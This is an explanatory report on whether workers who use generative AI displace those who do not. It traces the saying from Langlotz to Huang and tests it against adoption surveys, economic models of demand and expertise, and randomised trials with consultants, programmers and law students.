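# Do workers who use AI displace those who do not? The evidence from skilled professions and the case for retraining

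## The saying, where it came from and what it claims

"AI will not take your job, but a person using AI will" is a common saying about work and generative artificial intelligence, software such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini that produces text, computer code or images on request. Economists, professors and chief executives have all repeated it. It matters most to knowledge workers, such as lawyers, programmers, analysts and translators, who earn their living mainly by producing or applying specialised information. The saying compares two people in the same occupation, an AI user, who works with generative AI, and a non-user, who works without it. It claims that the user will sooner or later displace the non-user.

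Workers can be displaced without being dismissed. This happens to a translator whose regular client stops sending commissions, and to a law graduate who gets no interviews because someone or something else now does the work junior lawyers did.

Much practical advice depends on whether the saying is true. If it is, the remedy is AI upskilling, which teaches people to use AI in their current occupation, as when a translator learns to correct machine drafts. If the occupation itself is shrinking, they may need retraining for a different one, such as nursing.

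### From radiology to every occupation

An early version, and possibly the first, comes from medicine. Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford, used it in a talk at the annual meeting of the Radiological Society of North America on 27 November 2017. According to Stanford AIMI's *RSNA 2017*, an account of the talk, he was answering Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI. Hinton had told a *New Yorker* writer in 2016 that AI would obviously outperform radiologists within five years. Langlotz compared radiologists to airline pilots, who hand the monotonous parts of a flight to the autopilot and stay in the cockpit for the rest. He concluded that AI would not replace radiologists, "but radiologists who use AI will replace radiologists who don't."

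*Will Artificial Intelligence Replace Radiologists?* (Langlotz, 2019), an editorial in a radiology journal, ends with almost the same words. Most of its argument supports the first half of the saying. Algorithms at the time recognised one disease or a handful, while a catalogue of radiological diagnoses contained nearly 20,000 terms. The editorial also notes that the number of bank tellers in the United States grew from 485,000 in 1985 to 527,000 in 2002, even as the number of cash machines rose from 60,000 to 352,000.

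He offered much less support for the second half. He cited studies in which people and software together did better than either alone, but no case of radiologists with better tools taking work from their colleagues. One of his own examples counts against it. Radiologists had rushed to buy computer-aided detection systems for mammograms, but later research found that the systems made no appreciable difference to accuracy, so the buyers had gained little advantage over other radiologists. Langlotz also disclosed consulting fees and stock options from medical AI companies.

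Richard Baldwin, an economist at the Geneva Graduate Institute, took the idea beyond medicine at the World Economic Forum's Growth Summit in 2023. Mok's *It's not AI that is going to take your job* quotes him as saying, "It's somebody using AI that will take your job." His example was a nurse who becomes more capable with a medical AI tool, and he thought average workers had the most to gain. He later told Business Insider that he was unsure whether he had coined the phrase (*This phrase about AI not taking your job sounds smart*, 2024). He compared AI to a lawn mower or a power drill, which makes the job easier but still needs someone to operate it.

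The saying depends mostly on that comparison, which holds only as long as the tool needs an operator for each job. The same article mentions IBM, whose marketing chief said that automation had helped cut a human resources staff of 800 to 60, and the payments company Klarna, which credited its AI assistant with the work of 700 full-time agents. These are the companies' own accounts, but if they are right, most of those jobs went to software rather than to rival workers with better tools.

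Also in 2023, the *Harvard Business Review* used the saying as the headline of an interview with Karim Lakhani, a professor at Harvard Business School. HBS AI Institute's *AI Won’t Replace Humans* reproduces his advice that business leaders experiment and run internal bootcamps for all employees, technical or not. ArnoldIT's *A New Fear* (2023) quotes him as calling the transition inevitable and adding that its cost "keeps getting lower and lower." He meant this as good news for latecomers, but it also implies that the advantage of starting early is shrinking.

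The most prominent recent version comes from Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which makes the chips that most AI systems run on. In a May 2025 conversation, transcribed in Milken Institute's *A New Innovation Economy* (2025), Huang expects AI to affect every job, destroy some and create others, and warns that "you're going to lose your job to somebody who uses AI." In the same answer he calls AI one of the easiest technologies to use in history, since anyone who does not know how can ask the AI. This weakens his warning, because a skill that anyone can pick up by asking is unlikely to give a lasting advantage. PC Gamer reported a stronger form, in which no future programmer will be able to "hold their own typing by themselves." By April 2026, the rival had become "your coworker" in the headline of Angelo (2026), *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says you won’t lose your job to AI*. Huang's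 company profits when more people use AI, which is a reason to look for evidence from elsewhere, though not a reason to think he is wrong.

### Three claims in one sentence

The saying combines claims about competition between colleagues and about whether anyone can still work without AI with a promise to people who learn to use it. Any one of these could be true while the others are false.

If AI users take work from non-users, then among people with the same occupation, experience and past record, users should gain jobs, commissions and offers while non-users lose them. Non-users should lose most where most of their competitors have adopted AI. Higher earnings among users are not enough to establish the claim, because users can gain without anybody losing, for instance if clients buy more translation once it becomes cheaper. The claim fails if, in a fair comparison, users and non-users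 gain and lose work together.

A stronger claim is that working without AI is no longer a viable career. Someone at a disadvantage, such as a slow accountant, may still make a living. If the stronger claim is true, people who don't use AI cannot find jobs or clients at ordinary pay, and those who keep refusing to use it end up leaving the occupation. It would be refuted by a sizeable group of professionals who work without AI at normal rates and whom employers keep hiring. The answer could easily differ between occupations and change from year to year, so finding that psychotherapists could still make a living without AI in 2026 would be little evidence that programmers could in 2028.

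Another claim is that learning AI protects the learner. If it does, people who learn AI should keep their jobs and earnings better than similar people who do not. The claim is false if both groups lose work at the same rate, which can happen even where users outcompete non-users. In a hypothetical office, ten analysts have a fixed amount of work, enough for ten people working without AI, and AI lets each user do a quarter more. If five of them use AI, the office has the capacity of 11.25 unaided analysts, and the manager can let one non-user go. If all ten use it, capacity rises to 12.5, eight people are enough, and the two who leave are both AI users. All ten stay only if the workload also grows by a quarter.

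The polling company Gallup found that workers who use AI frequently are twice as likely as other workers to fear displacement. They may work in the occupations most at risk, and fear is a poor measure of actual job loss, but the finding does not fit well with the idea that learning AI brings security.

### The rival claim: AI displaces users and non-users alike

The rival view is that AI does the work itself, so employers need fewer workers, whether or not those workers use AI. In May 2025, Fortune (2025) contrasted Huang's view with that of Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. Amodei has kept to his view. *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years* (Puri, 2026) reported his warning on 25 November 2026. Earlier that month, *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Wipe Out 50% of White-Collar Jobs* (Ishtiaque, 2026) reported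 his forecast that AI could disrupt half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. The headline omits "entry-level", which makes the forecast sound much larger than it is.

Anthropic has also outlined how the US job market might change under three levels of disruption. *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* (Jassem, 2026) leads with the loss of one white-collar job in five within four years. This is a scenario of what could happen under certain assumptions, not a forecast.

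The best-known sceptical forecast comes from Peter McCrory, head of economics at the same company, Anthropic. In July 2026 he wrote that he and his colleagues "don't see significant impact of AI on the U.S. labor market" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*). According to *Anthropic经济主管反驳CEO* (中财网, 2026), a Chinese news report, Amodei has spoken of unemployment reaching 10 to 20%, while McCrory pointed to a US rate of 4.2% in June and expected no marked rise because of AI for at least a year.

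A longer Chinese account, 凤凰网's *Anthropic：AI没有导致失业率的增加* (2026), sets out his reasons. In the US government's catalogue of occupations, McCrory found none in which people systematically use Claude for every task. People still have to coordinate with others, meet face to face and handle physical things. These tasks limit how much AI can speed up the whole job and make the people who can do them more valuable. He also observed that users who bring more expertise to their requests tend to get more complex work from Claude. Unemployment had not risen faster in the occupations whose tasks people most often hand over to Claude. He conceded that young workers were finding it harder to get into those occupations, but thought a general slowdown in hiring since 2022 could explain much of that. He would change his mind if unemployment in those occupations began rising faster than in others, or if human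 expertise became less valuable when AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, do the work.

The two forecasts conflict less than the headlines suggest because they differ in scope. McCrory's covers the whole labour force over one year, while Amodei's covers only entry-level office work over up to five years. Entry-level office workers could struggle for some time before the national unemployment rate changed much. Neither man distinguishes workers who use AI from those who do not. But if Amodei is right, learning to use AI would largely fail to protect beginners, because it may determine who gets the remaining entry-level jobs but cannot restore the lost ones.

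Employees' reports give the rival view limited support. Kemp, in *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes*, describes a Gallup survey of 23,717 US employees from February 2026. Employees in organisations that had adopted AI were more likely than others to say that their employer was expanding (34% against 28%), but also more likely to say that it was cutting staff (23% against 16%). Among the adopters, reports of cuts outnumbered reports of growth only at organisations with 10,000 or more employees, by 33% to 30%. At equally large organisations without AI, 36% of employees reported growth and 23% reported cuts. Large adopters may differ from large non-adopters in many other ways, so AI need not be the cause. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27% of workers fear that technology could make their job obsolete, up seven percentage points in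 a year.

### How many people use AI, and for how much of their work

According to Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence*, 53% of US employees in August 2026 used AI at work at least a few times a year, 32% at least a few times a week, and 16% every day. Daily use was 44% in technology, 29% in finance and 24% in professional services.

The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming run a separate national survey that also measures hours. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* summarises their results. The share of employed adults who had used generative AI for work in the past week rose from 28.2% in the third quarter of 2024 to 39.2% in the second quarter of 2026. Over roughly the same period, the share of all US work hours in which people used it rose only from 4.1% to 6.3%.

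Most of the gap arises because the two figures measure different things. In a headcount, someone who opens a chatbot once a week counts the same as someone who works with it all day. To measure hours, Bick, Blandin and Deming, in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted*, ask people who used AI in the past week how many workdays they used it and how long they spent actively using it on those days. People answer in brackets, such as 15 minutes to an hour, so the researchers calculate the lowest and highest totals that fit the answers and take the midpoint. Non-users count as zero. Someone who used AI on one day for between 15 minutes and an hour therefore adds one person to the headcount and about 37 minutes to the hours, or 1.6% of a 40-hour week.

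Dividing 6.3 by 39.2 shows that people who used AI in a given week did so for roughly 16% of their hours, or about six and a half hours out of 40, assuming they worked weeks of ordinary length. For the rest of the week they worked without AI, as non-users do. Many people who call themselves users also go whole weeks without it. In the U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026), 30% of those who use AI at work had not used it in the previous week, and only 24% had used it every day.

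Knowledge workers use AI more than other workers. In computer and mathematical occupations, the share of work hours spent actively using AI rose from 9.2% in late 2024 to 15.1% in the second quarter of 2026. In business and financial occupations, Bick and colleagues recorded a rise from 4.7% to 8.4%. That share dipped to 2.4% in between, which suggests that quarterly figures for single groups are noisy. The measure probably also misses work that AI agents do unattended, which is becoming common. If an agent writes code for an hour while the programmer sits in a meeting, the hour may not count because the programmer was not actively using AI.

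Surveys disagree on whether AI use at work is rising. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* notes that it has recently fallen in a series by Hartley and colleagues, while series by Gallup and by Bick and colleagues show it climbing towards half of all workers.

### Why a plain comparison of users and non-users misleads

Since few data sets record who uses AI, many researchers rely on exposure, an estimate of how much of an occupation's work AI could do or help with. Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), which draws on the survey by Bick and colleagues, finds that some exposure scores account for about half of the variation in actual use between occupations. But the scores can be far off for particular occupations. They predicted that 61% of medical secretaries and administrative assistants would use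 AI, but 16.8% did. Among repairers of computers and office machines, 75.7% did, about twice the predicted rate. An exposure score is also a poor guide to whether a particular person uses AI, because in most occupations some workers do and most do not. Programming is an exception, with about 80% of programmers using AI.

People who take up AI already differ from those who do not, a problem researchers call selection. Jones (2026), in *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed*, found that AI users are more likely to hold good jobs to begin with. Bailey (2026), in *Who Benefits From AI?*, cites census data in which 77% of adults in households earning $150,000 or more had used AI in the previous two months, against 42% in households earning under $25,000. A survey that found AI users better paid and more secure would therefore prove very little about AI's effect, because they would probably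 have had those advantages anyway.

The cleanest remedy is a randomised trial, in which researchers decide by lot who receives access to AI, for example, or a place on a course. With enough people, the two groups will be alike in talent, ambition and education, so the researchers can attribute later differences to what they handed out. What they measure still matters. Bailey mentions research by Google in which a single training session tripled daily AI use among women in the UK. Upskilling courses aim to increase use, but the increase does not show whether the women were any more likely to keep their jobs. Trials also tend to be short, because researchers can easily assign AI at random for an afternoon's task but would find it very hard to assign some people to work without it for the next ten years.

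## What economic models predict for users, non-users and the whole occupation

Economic models can show what happens to an occupation once most of its members use AI, if the models' assumptions hold. A trial that lasts an afternoon cannot show this. Even a small model can separate the claims that the saying combines.

Suppose 1,000 freelance translators each translate 20 documents a week at $50 apiece, earning $1,000. AI then lets anyone who uses it translate 25 documents in the same hours, a gain of 25%. (Experiments have measured both smaller and larger gains.) The first translator to adopt it sells 25 documents at the old price and earns $1,250. Her five extra documents barely affect her colleagues, because the market is 20,000 documents a week. Four translators would have to adopt AI to add the 20 documents that one produces without it, so no single user displaces a non-user.

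Once most translators have adopted AI, they have more to sell and cut their prices to sell it. The price settles at $40, down from $50. A user then earns 25 × $40 = $1,000, the same as before AI. The price settles there because newcomers would join if translation paid better than comparable work, and translators would leave for other jobs if it paid worse. Anyone who still works without AI sells 20 documents at $40 and earns $800, or 20% less than before.

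The user earns 25% more than the non-user both at the start and at the end. The gap exists at the start because she has gained $250, and at the end because he has lost $200. A survey taken at the end would show a 25% premium for using AI, although no user would be earning more than before AI arrived.

### How many translators remain

Whether the occupation grows or shrinks depends on the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. If this elasticity, e, is the same at every price, clients buy 1.25^e times as many documents when the price falls to 1/1.25 of its old level. Each translator now produces 1.25 times as many documents as before, so the number of translators needed is 1.25^e / 1.25 = 1.25^(e−1) times the old number.

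Getting there takes time because people are slow to change occupation. If all but a few translators have adopted AI and nobody has yet left or joined the occupation, the price must fall until clients buy everything the 1,000 translators produce.

| Elasticity of demand | User's weekly pay before anyone leaves or joins | Non-user's weekly pay before anyone leaves or joins | Documents sold per week in the end | Translators in the end |
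|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $800 | $640 | 22,360 | 894 |
| 1 | $1,000 | $800 | 25,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | $1,118 | $894 | 31,250 | 1,250 |

In every row, users end up earning $1,000 and non-users $800. The hypothetical office of ten analysts with a fixed workload is the case of zero elasticity. The formula then gives 0.8, so two of the ten lose their jobs.

At an elasticity of 0.5, 106 of the 1,000 translators leave. Non-users earn the least, so they have the strongest reason to go. If at least 106 translators had refused AI, all the departures could come from that group and every user could stay. If only 50 had refused, at least 56 users would also have to leave. Learning AI therefore protects a translator in a shrinking market only while enough of her colleagues have not learned it.

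### What changes for employees, and for people whom AI does not help

The example assumes that clients pay by the piece and do not care how a translator works, that anyone can enter the trade, and that AI costs nothing. It also assumes that free entry brings users' hourly earnings back to their old level.

When the price of a document falls, salaries do not fall with it. An agency might pay an AI user and a non-user $1,000 a week each. Before the price falls, the agency keeps the extra $250 that the user brings in, unless she can bargain for a share. Afterward, it gets work worth $1,000 from the user and $800 from the non-user. Employers find it hard to cut one person's salary, so the non-user risks dismissal or a failed job application more than lower pay. The agency can also end the competition between users and non-users by requiring everyone to use AI.

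AI does not help all workers equally. *The Directions of Technical Change* (Koren, Bárány and Wohak, 2026) models a worker whose scarce resource is time. Instructing an AI tool and checking its output take hours that she could spend on the work itself. The tool helps her only if it produces more per hour of supervision than she would produce in that hour by doing the same mix of tasks, and if it supplies something her job is short of. A tool that drafts very well does little for a barrister who already has plenty of drafts but too little time to prepare witnesses.

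Such a person loses nothing by working without AI, and others do best using it for only part of the job. But Koren and colleagues study one worker in a given job and leave out competition. If AI suits most of the barrister's colleagues and their fees fall, hers may fall too.

### Farmers on a treadmill

In 1958, the American agricultural economist Willard Cochrane described much the same sequence among farmers. The first farmers to adopt a better method profit because the price has not yet fallen. As their neighbours copy them, output grows and the price falls, and the remaining farmers then have to adopt the method to keep up. Cochrane concluded that "the average farmer is on a treadmill with respect to technological advance" (quoted in Godden, 1986, *Agricultural Product Prices and Farm Technological Change*).

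Weltagrarbericht's *Historical Analysis of the Effectiveness of AKST Systems in Promoting Innovation*, an international assessment of agriculture, describes how farmers who are too poor, old or ill to adopt new technology eventually drop out. The remaining farmers, usually those who made the early profits, take over the land of those who leave.

Cochrane's account depends on a steady supply of new methods, which AI provides. If a second tool raises translators' output by another 25%, the price falls to $32. Someone who never adopted AI then earns $640, and someone who stopped at the first tool earns $800, the same as a non-user earned after the first tool. AI users therefore have to keep adopting new tools to keep their pay from falling.

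He also assumed that demand for farm products is inelastic. Demand for many professional services may be elastic, and where it is, the treadmill can operate while the occupation grows.

Godden objected that falling prices should discourage farmers from investing in new methods. He pointed out that in Britain between 1950 and 1970, the quality-adjusted price of farm plant fell even faster than the price of farm produce, so farmers had good reason to buy plant anyway. He also criticised Cochrane for treating adoption as free. Both objections concern why farmers adopt new methods, and a farmer who does not adopt them still earns less once the price of produce has fallen.

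### Why the same technology first adds jobs and later cuts them

*Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (2019), by the Boston University economist James Bessen, models how demand shapes the effect of automation on an industry's own workforce. In the model, competition drives the price down to the wage divided by output per worker, which gives the figure of 0.8. A 1% rise in output per worker then changes employment by e − 1 per cent, where e is the price elasticity of demand. Employment therefore grows if e is above one and falls if it is below one.

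Employment in American cotton mills first grew and later shrank as output per worker rose. Output per worker rose nearly thirtyfold during the nineteenth century, but people bought a hundred times as much cotton cloth, so mills hired more workers. Between 1958 and 2011, employment of production workers in the wider industry that weaves cotton and synthetic cloth fell from over 300,000 to 16,000. Bessen attributes the reversal to a change in the elasticity of demand, which he estimates very roughly at 2.13 for cotton in 1810 and 0.02 in 1995. His estimates also fell for steel, from 3.49 in 1860 to 0.16 in 1982, and for cars, from 6.77 in 1910 to 0.15 in 2007. A 25% gain in output per worker would raise employment by about 29% at cotton's 1810 elasticity, but cut it by about 20% at the 1995 elasticity.

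Bessen's explanation is that people buy cloth for its most valuable uses first. When cloth is expensive, they can afford little more than a set of clothes, so a lower price leads to many new purchases, such as curtains. Once it is cheap, they already have nearly all the cloth they want, and a further price cut adds few purchases. Similarly, cheaper legal advice could bring in many people who now do without a lawyer, whereas a company that needs one audit a year will not order a second because the price fell. These are guesses about elasticity, and Bessen treats how demand will respond to AI as a question for research.

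Bessen's model covers only technology that helps workers produce more. If machines replace workers completely, demand for the product no longer creates demand for people. Bessen thought this would remain rare for the next ten or twenty years. Of 271 occupations in the 1950 US census, he found only one, elevator operator, that had disappeared largely because of automation. But when he wrote that AI failed "miserably" at many human tasks, it could do far fewer of them than it can now. His result for elastic demand still holds where people remain necessary, but the number of occupations it covers may be shrinking.

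### Pay depends on which tasks AI removes

Free entry is the weakest assumption in the translators' example, because not everyone can translate. *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) accounts for this limit by treating an occupation as a bundle of tasks, some of which need expertise and some of which almost anyone can do. A worker must be able to do every task that machines have not taken over. If automation removes the easy tasks, the remaining job is harder, so fewer people qualify and pay rises. If it removes the hard tasks, more people qualify and their competition lowers pay.

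Accounting clerks in the United States lost mostly easy tasks, such as basic bookkeeping, to computers and kept the problems that needed judgement. Autor and Thompson estimate that between 1980 and 2018 their real hourly pay rose from $13.07 to $18.17, while their number fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million. Stock and inventory clerks lost their hard tasks, such as computing prices, and kept the counting and stocking. Their pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43 an hour, while their number rose from 538,000 to 1.48 million.

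The pattern extends beyond the two kinds of clerk. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) reports that, across 303 occupations, wages rose by 18% when the expertise an occupation required rose by one standard deviation.

The number of accounting clerks may be falling simply because clients already have all the bookkeeping they want, which would be Bessen's explanation. The model in *Expertise* rules this out by assuming an elasticity of demand above one, so that clients always want much more bookkeeping when it gets cheaper, but Autor and Thompson accept that the assumption may be wrong here. If the numbers are falling because too few people qualify, a clerk can save her career by learning the harder tasks, but if Bessen's explanation is right, some well-qualified clerks will have to leave the occupation.

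For the translators, how far the price falls depends on how much expertise the remaining work requires. If AI leaves people only the hard passages, few newcomers can compete, the price stays above $40 and users keep part of their gain. If it leaves work that anyone who knows two languages can do, newcomers may push the price down to, say, $36. A user then earns $900 and a non-user $720, so both are worse off than before AI.

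AI could raise pay for some workers in an occupation and lower it for others. Autor and Thompson expect senior software engineers' pay to rise because AI takes over routine coding and leaves them the design work. Junior engineers were useful mainly because they could write working code, which AI now does faster and more cheaply, so they expect entry-level pay to fall, though more people may enter the field. In their model, automation always raises total output but never leaves every worker better off.

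### More people doing expert work

Lowering the barriers to a profession hurts people already in it and helps those outside it. *AI Could Actually Help Rebuild The Middle Class* (Autor, 2024) argues for the benefit to outsiders, using the example of nurse practitioners. These are American nurses with an additional master's degree who diagnose patients and prescribe drugs, which once only doctors could do. Their number nearly tripled between 2011 and 2022, to about 224,000, and their median salary reached $125,900. Autor believes AI could open other expert work in the same way, by guiding people with some training through decisions that now require a doctor, a lawyer or a programmer.

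Training remains necessary in Autor's account, because a video on rewiring a fuse box is useful to an electrician but may give an amateur an electric shock. Rules would also have to change, as they did for nurse practitioners, who gained their powers only after a long fight with the doctors' lobby. Autor considers all this attainable but does not forecast it, and he doubts that the people who lose from AI will be the ones who gain.

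If he is right, the AI user who takes your job may come from a different, lower-paid occupation. A doctor could lose patients to a nurse practitioner who uses an AI tool, and adopting the same tool would not restore the scarcity that kept the doctor's fees high.

### When AI needs no operator

In chess, teams of a person and a computer briefly beat both people and computers playing alone, until computers improved enough that a human partner no longer helped. Autor and Thompson suspect that customer service may be going the same way.

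*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) models an economy in which AI can fully replace some workers. Once AI is good enough to compete with them, their pay falls with the price of AI, even while total output grows. They move to tasks that AI does not do and earn less, rather than becoming unemployed. Workers who are neither replaced by AI nor needed to produce it see their pay rise in line with the economy, and the pay of people who build AI rises faster. Jackson and Kanik assume, rather than find, that AI can replace work such as translation and routine coding but does not replace people such as doctors and teachers.

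Suppose AI alone could deliver an acceptable translation for $30. No translator could charge more, so a user would earn $750 a week and a non-user $600. At $10, they would earn $250 and $200. The user would still earn 25% more, but that would be no reason to stay in translation, and both would look for other work long before the price fell that far.

### "True, but utterly useless"

Sangeet Choudary (2025), in *The many fallacies of 'AI won't take your job'*, calls the saying "true, but utterly useless." He finds eight fallacies in it, most of which rest on the assumption that jobs, firms and pay will stay the same while only the tools change. He writes that word processors made editing so easy that typing became a small part of everyone's work and no longer justified a full-time job, whereas typists had expected to lose out to other typists who used the new tool. Session musicians kept their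 jobs but lost income, because streaming brought them more recordings to play on at rates too low to justify the effort. He also argues that the gains from faster work go to whoever coordinates it, such as the fashion company Shein rather than the factories that supply it.

The translators' example supports him on productivity. After the price falls, users produce 25% more for the same money, and the whole gain goes to clients. If a platform paid translators $40 and still charged clients $50, the gain would go to the platform instead.

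The session musicians fit the example less well. At an elasticity of 2, clients buy 56% more documents at a lower rate per document, much as with the recordings, but users' weekly pay returns to its starting level. It would stay lower only if newcomers were willing to accept less or musicians were slow to leave a trade they love.

The typists do not fit the example at all, because it assumes that clients will keep buying documents from translators. Autor and Thompson similarly assume that people in an occupation still do whatever work the machines leave, but other people took over the typists' remaining work. Translators would be in the same position if clients ran their documents through AI and checked the results themselves, and no skill with AI would bring those clients back. This is Choudary's best point, though he argues from historical analogies without figures, in a post that also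 promotes his book.

Comparing users with non-users is still of some use. In the example, a translator who adopts AI earns 25% more than one who refuses, whatever the price. But the comparison does not show whether she will earn as much as she used to.

### The amount of work is not fixed, but an occupation can still shrink

Economists have long criticised the "lump-of-labour fallacy", the idea that there is a fixed amount of work, so any work machines do is lost to people. In May 2026, David George, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, used this criticism to dismiss predictions of an AI job apocalypse, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The AI job apocalypse is 'unhelpful marketing, bad economics and worse history'*. George argued that people always find new things to want and that someone has to provide them. He gave the spreadsheet as an example, writing that the US had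 lost about a million bookkeepers and gained about 1.5 million financial analysts.

The translator example shows why the argument is sound, though limited. At an elasticity of 0.5, clients spend about $894,000 a week on translation instead of $1 million. The $106,000 they save equals what the 106 translators who left used to earn. Clients can spend it on other things, which pays for other people's work.

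The 106 may not be able to do that work. The argument concerns total employment, whereas the saying is about keeping a particular job. Autor notes that agriculture fell from about 35% of US employment in 1900 to about 1% in 2022, while the economy created plenty of other work. Autor and Thompson, who also reject the fallacy, observe that displaced factory workers rarely became programmers. In *Automation and Jobs*, Bessen (2019) expects automation to cause many disruptive moves to new industries and occupations, but not mass unemployment.

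The argument also assumes that people will do the new work. The economist Anton Korinek, whom Lichtenberg cites among George's critics, thinks that sufficiently general AI would make human labour optional for the economy. George's firm has invested billions in AI, so it has an interest in the public believing that human labour will still be needed. His historical examples are real, but they involve machines that could do much less.

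### When the saying holds and when it fails

AI users take work from non-users when AI raises output in the particular job, a person still has to operate it, buyers compare only results and prices, and many workers still decline to use AI. If AI does not help with the job, as with the barrister, a user has no advantage.

Whether someone can make a living without AI depends mostly on the size of the productivity gain and on what clients will pay for. If translators who use AI charge $40, one who works without it needs clients who will pay $50, a 25% premium, to earn what she used to. If AI doubled users' output and halved the price, she would need clients to pay twice the going rate.

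Learning to use AI protects workers most where demand is elastic, or where the work left to people is hard for newcomers to learn. It offers little protection where demand is inelastic and nearly everyone has already adopted AI, or where the remaining work is easy. It cannot save workers' jobs when buyers can get an acceptable result from AI without hiring anyone.

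## Experiments with AI, without AI and with AI alone

The 25% gain in the translators' example was an assumption. Researchers measure real gains with randomised trials, but most of these compare AI users with non-users and don't test AI working alone. A worker who outperforms non-users can still lose the work to AI itself. She keeps it only if she improves on what AI would deliver without her and the improvement is worth more than she costs.

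### Consultants who trusted AI when it was wrong

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2026) reports a 2023 trial of GPT-4, the most capable model available at the time. The participants were 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a firm that hires about 1% of its applicants. Karim Lakhani, whose *Harvard Business Review* interview had the saying as its headline, was one of the two researchers who led the trial.

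Each consultant first did a task without AI to set a baseline. The researchers then randomly assigned the consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 plus training videos and documents on how to prompt it.

About half of the consultants had to develop a new shoe for a neglected market through 18 tasks, such as proposing ideas, dividing the market into segments and drafting a press release. The researchers had checked beforehand that GPT-4 could do such tasks well. Consultants with AI completed 12.2% more tasks and reached the last one in 25.1% less time. Graders who did not know who had used AI gave the AI users' work higher marks. The half of the consultants who had done worse on the first task improved more, but the other half improved too.

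The other half had to advise the chief executive of a fictional company on which of its brands had the most potential. A spreadsheet seemed to hold all the necessary data, but interviews with company insiders contained details that changed the answer. The researchers designed the case so that anyone who simply pasted it into GPT-4 would choose the wrong brand.

| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and prompting lesson |
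|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe tasks: share completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Shoe tasks: quality (1 to 10) | 4.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Brand case: share who were right | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Brand case: minutes spent | 38 | 31 | 26 |
| Brand case: persuasiveness of the advice (1 to 10) | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

On the brand case, AI users were faster and more persuasive but more often wrong. The graders who scored persuasiveness did not know the right answer, and they gave AI users higher marks even when the advice was wrong. Many real clients do not know the right answer either, so a consultant who uses AI could give worse advice than one who does not and still win the work.

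The prompting lesson was the part of the trial closest to AI upskilling, and it helped only where AI was already helping. On the shoe tasks, it added 0.2 points to quality. On the brand case, consultants who took the lesson were right less often than those who had GPT-4 but no lesson. The evidence for that difference is weaker, since chance would produce a gap this large about eight times in 100 if the lesson made no difference. Those who took the lesson also spent five minutes less on the case, so they may have trusted the model more and checked it less. A lesson in checking might have worked better, but the trial did not include one.

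Current models are far better than GPT-4, and one of them might well solve the brand case. Dell'Acqua and colleagues expect the range of tasks AI can do to keep growing. The study also had only one task like the brand case, so the 84%, 71% and 60% are weak evidence of how often AI misleads consultants in ordinary work. The finding that gave the study its title may last, though. Two jobs can look equally hard to an experienced professional even though AI does one well and the other badly.

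The measured gain also depends on who grades the work and what they grade. When footwear design specialists rated only the creativity of the shoe ideas, AI raised the scores by 12 to 14%, less than half the gain in the main analysis. When they graded all 18 tasks, the gain was 36 to 39%, slightly more than in the main analysis.

### Bigger gains from newer tools

The largest trials with programmers also used early tools. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, by Cui and colleagues, combined three experiments with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed Fortune 100 company. Each company gave a random group of developers an assistant that suggested code completions as they typed. Developers with the assistant completed 26% more tasks. The standard error, which measures uncertainty from chance, was 10.3 percentage points, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere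 from about 6% to 46%. Less experienced developers were more likely to adopt the assistant and gained more from it.

Trials with law students show how quickly such results can become outdated. Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024), in *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, found that GPT-4 made students much faster but improved the quality of their legal analysis only slightly and inconsistently. In late 2024, Schwarcz and different colleagues tested two newer tools: o1-preview, an early model that works through a problem before answering, and Vincent AI, which looks up legal sources and bases its answers on them. According to Michigan Law (2025), 127 students each did six tasks, such as drafting a contract or writing an email to a client. Each student did two tasks without AI and two with each tool, assigned at random.

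This time the quality of the work improved as well. *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) reports productivity gains of 50% to 130% in five of the six tasks. At the upper end, one user does the work of more than two non-users. Vincent AI did not increase the number of hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements such as citations of cases that do not exist. Two law firms helped to pay for the study, and the makers of both tools provided them free. The participants were students, and experienced lawyers might gain less. But both tools are now two years old, so current ones may well help more.

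In a second trial at the University of Minnesota, about 100 law students read source materials, applied them to a client's problem and then revised a memo. AI improved overall performance by nearly 60%, according to Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning*. The American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* reports that the students who had used AI early on also did better later, when they no longer had it. This suggests AI had helped them understand the law, at least over a single exercise.

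### Who gains most

Several of these trials found larger gains among weaker or less experienced workers. In *Does Generative AI Narrow Education-Based Productivity Gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) looked for the same pattern across very different levels of schooling by giving 1,174 adults a general business problem and letting some use an AI assistant. Without AI, the more educated group outperformed the less educated group by 0.548 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely scores vary between people. With AI, the lead shrank to 0.139.

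This fits both Autor's hope that AI will let more people do expert work and his warning about who might lose. If the same happened in a profession, a graduate who adopted AI would keep only a quarter of her lead over less educated rivals who also adopted it. She would produce more than before but be easier to replace. But the task needed no specialist knowledge, so the result may not hold in fields such as tax law.

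In a follow-up exercise without AI, the more educated group was still ahead. The assistant had helped less educated people do the task without giving them the underlying skills. Their new advantage would last only as long as they had access to AI and employers accepted work done with it.

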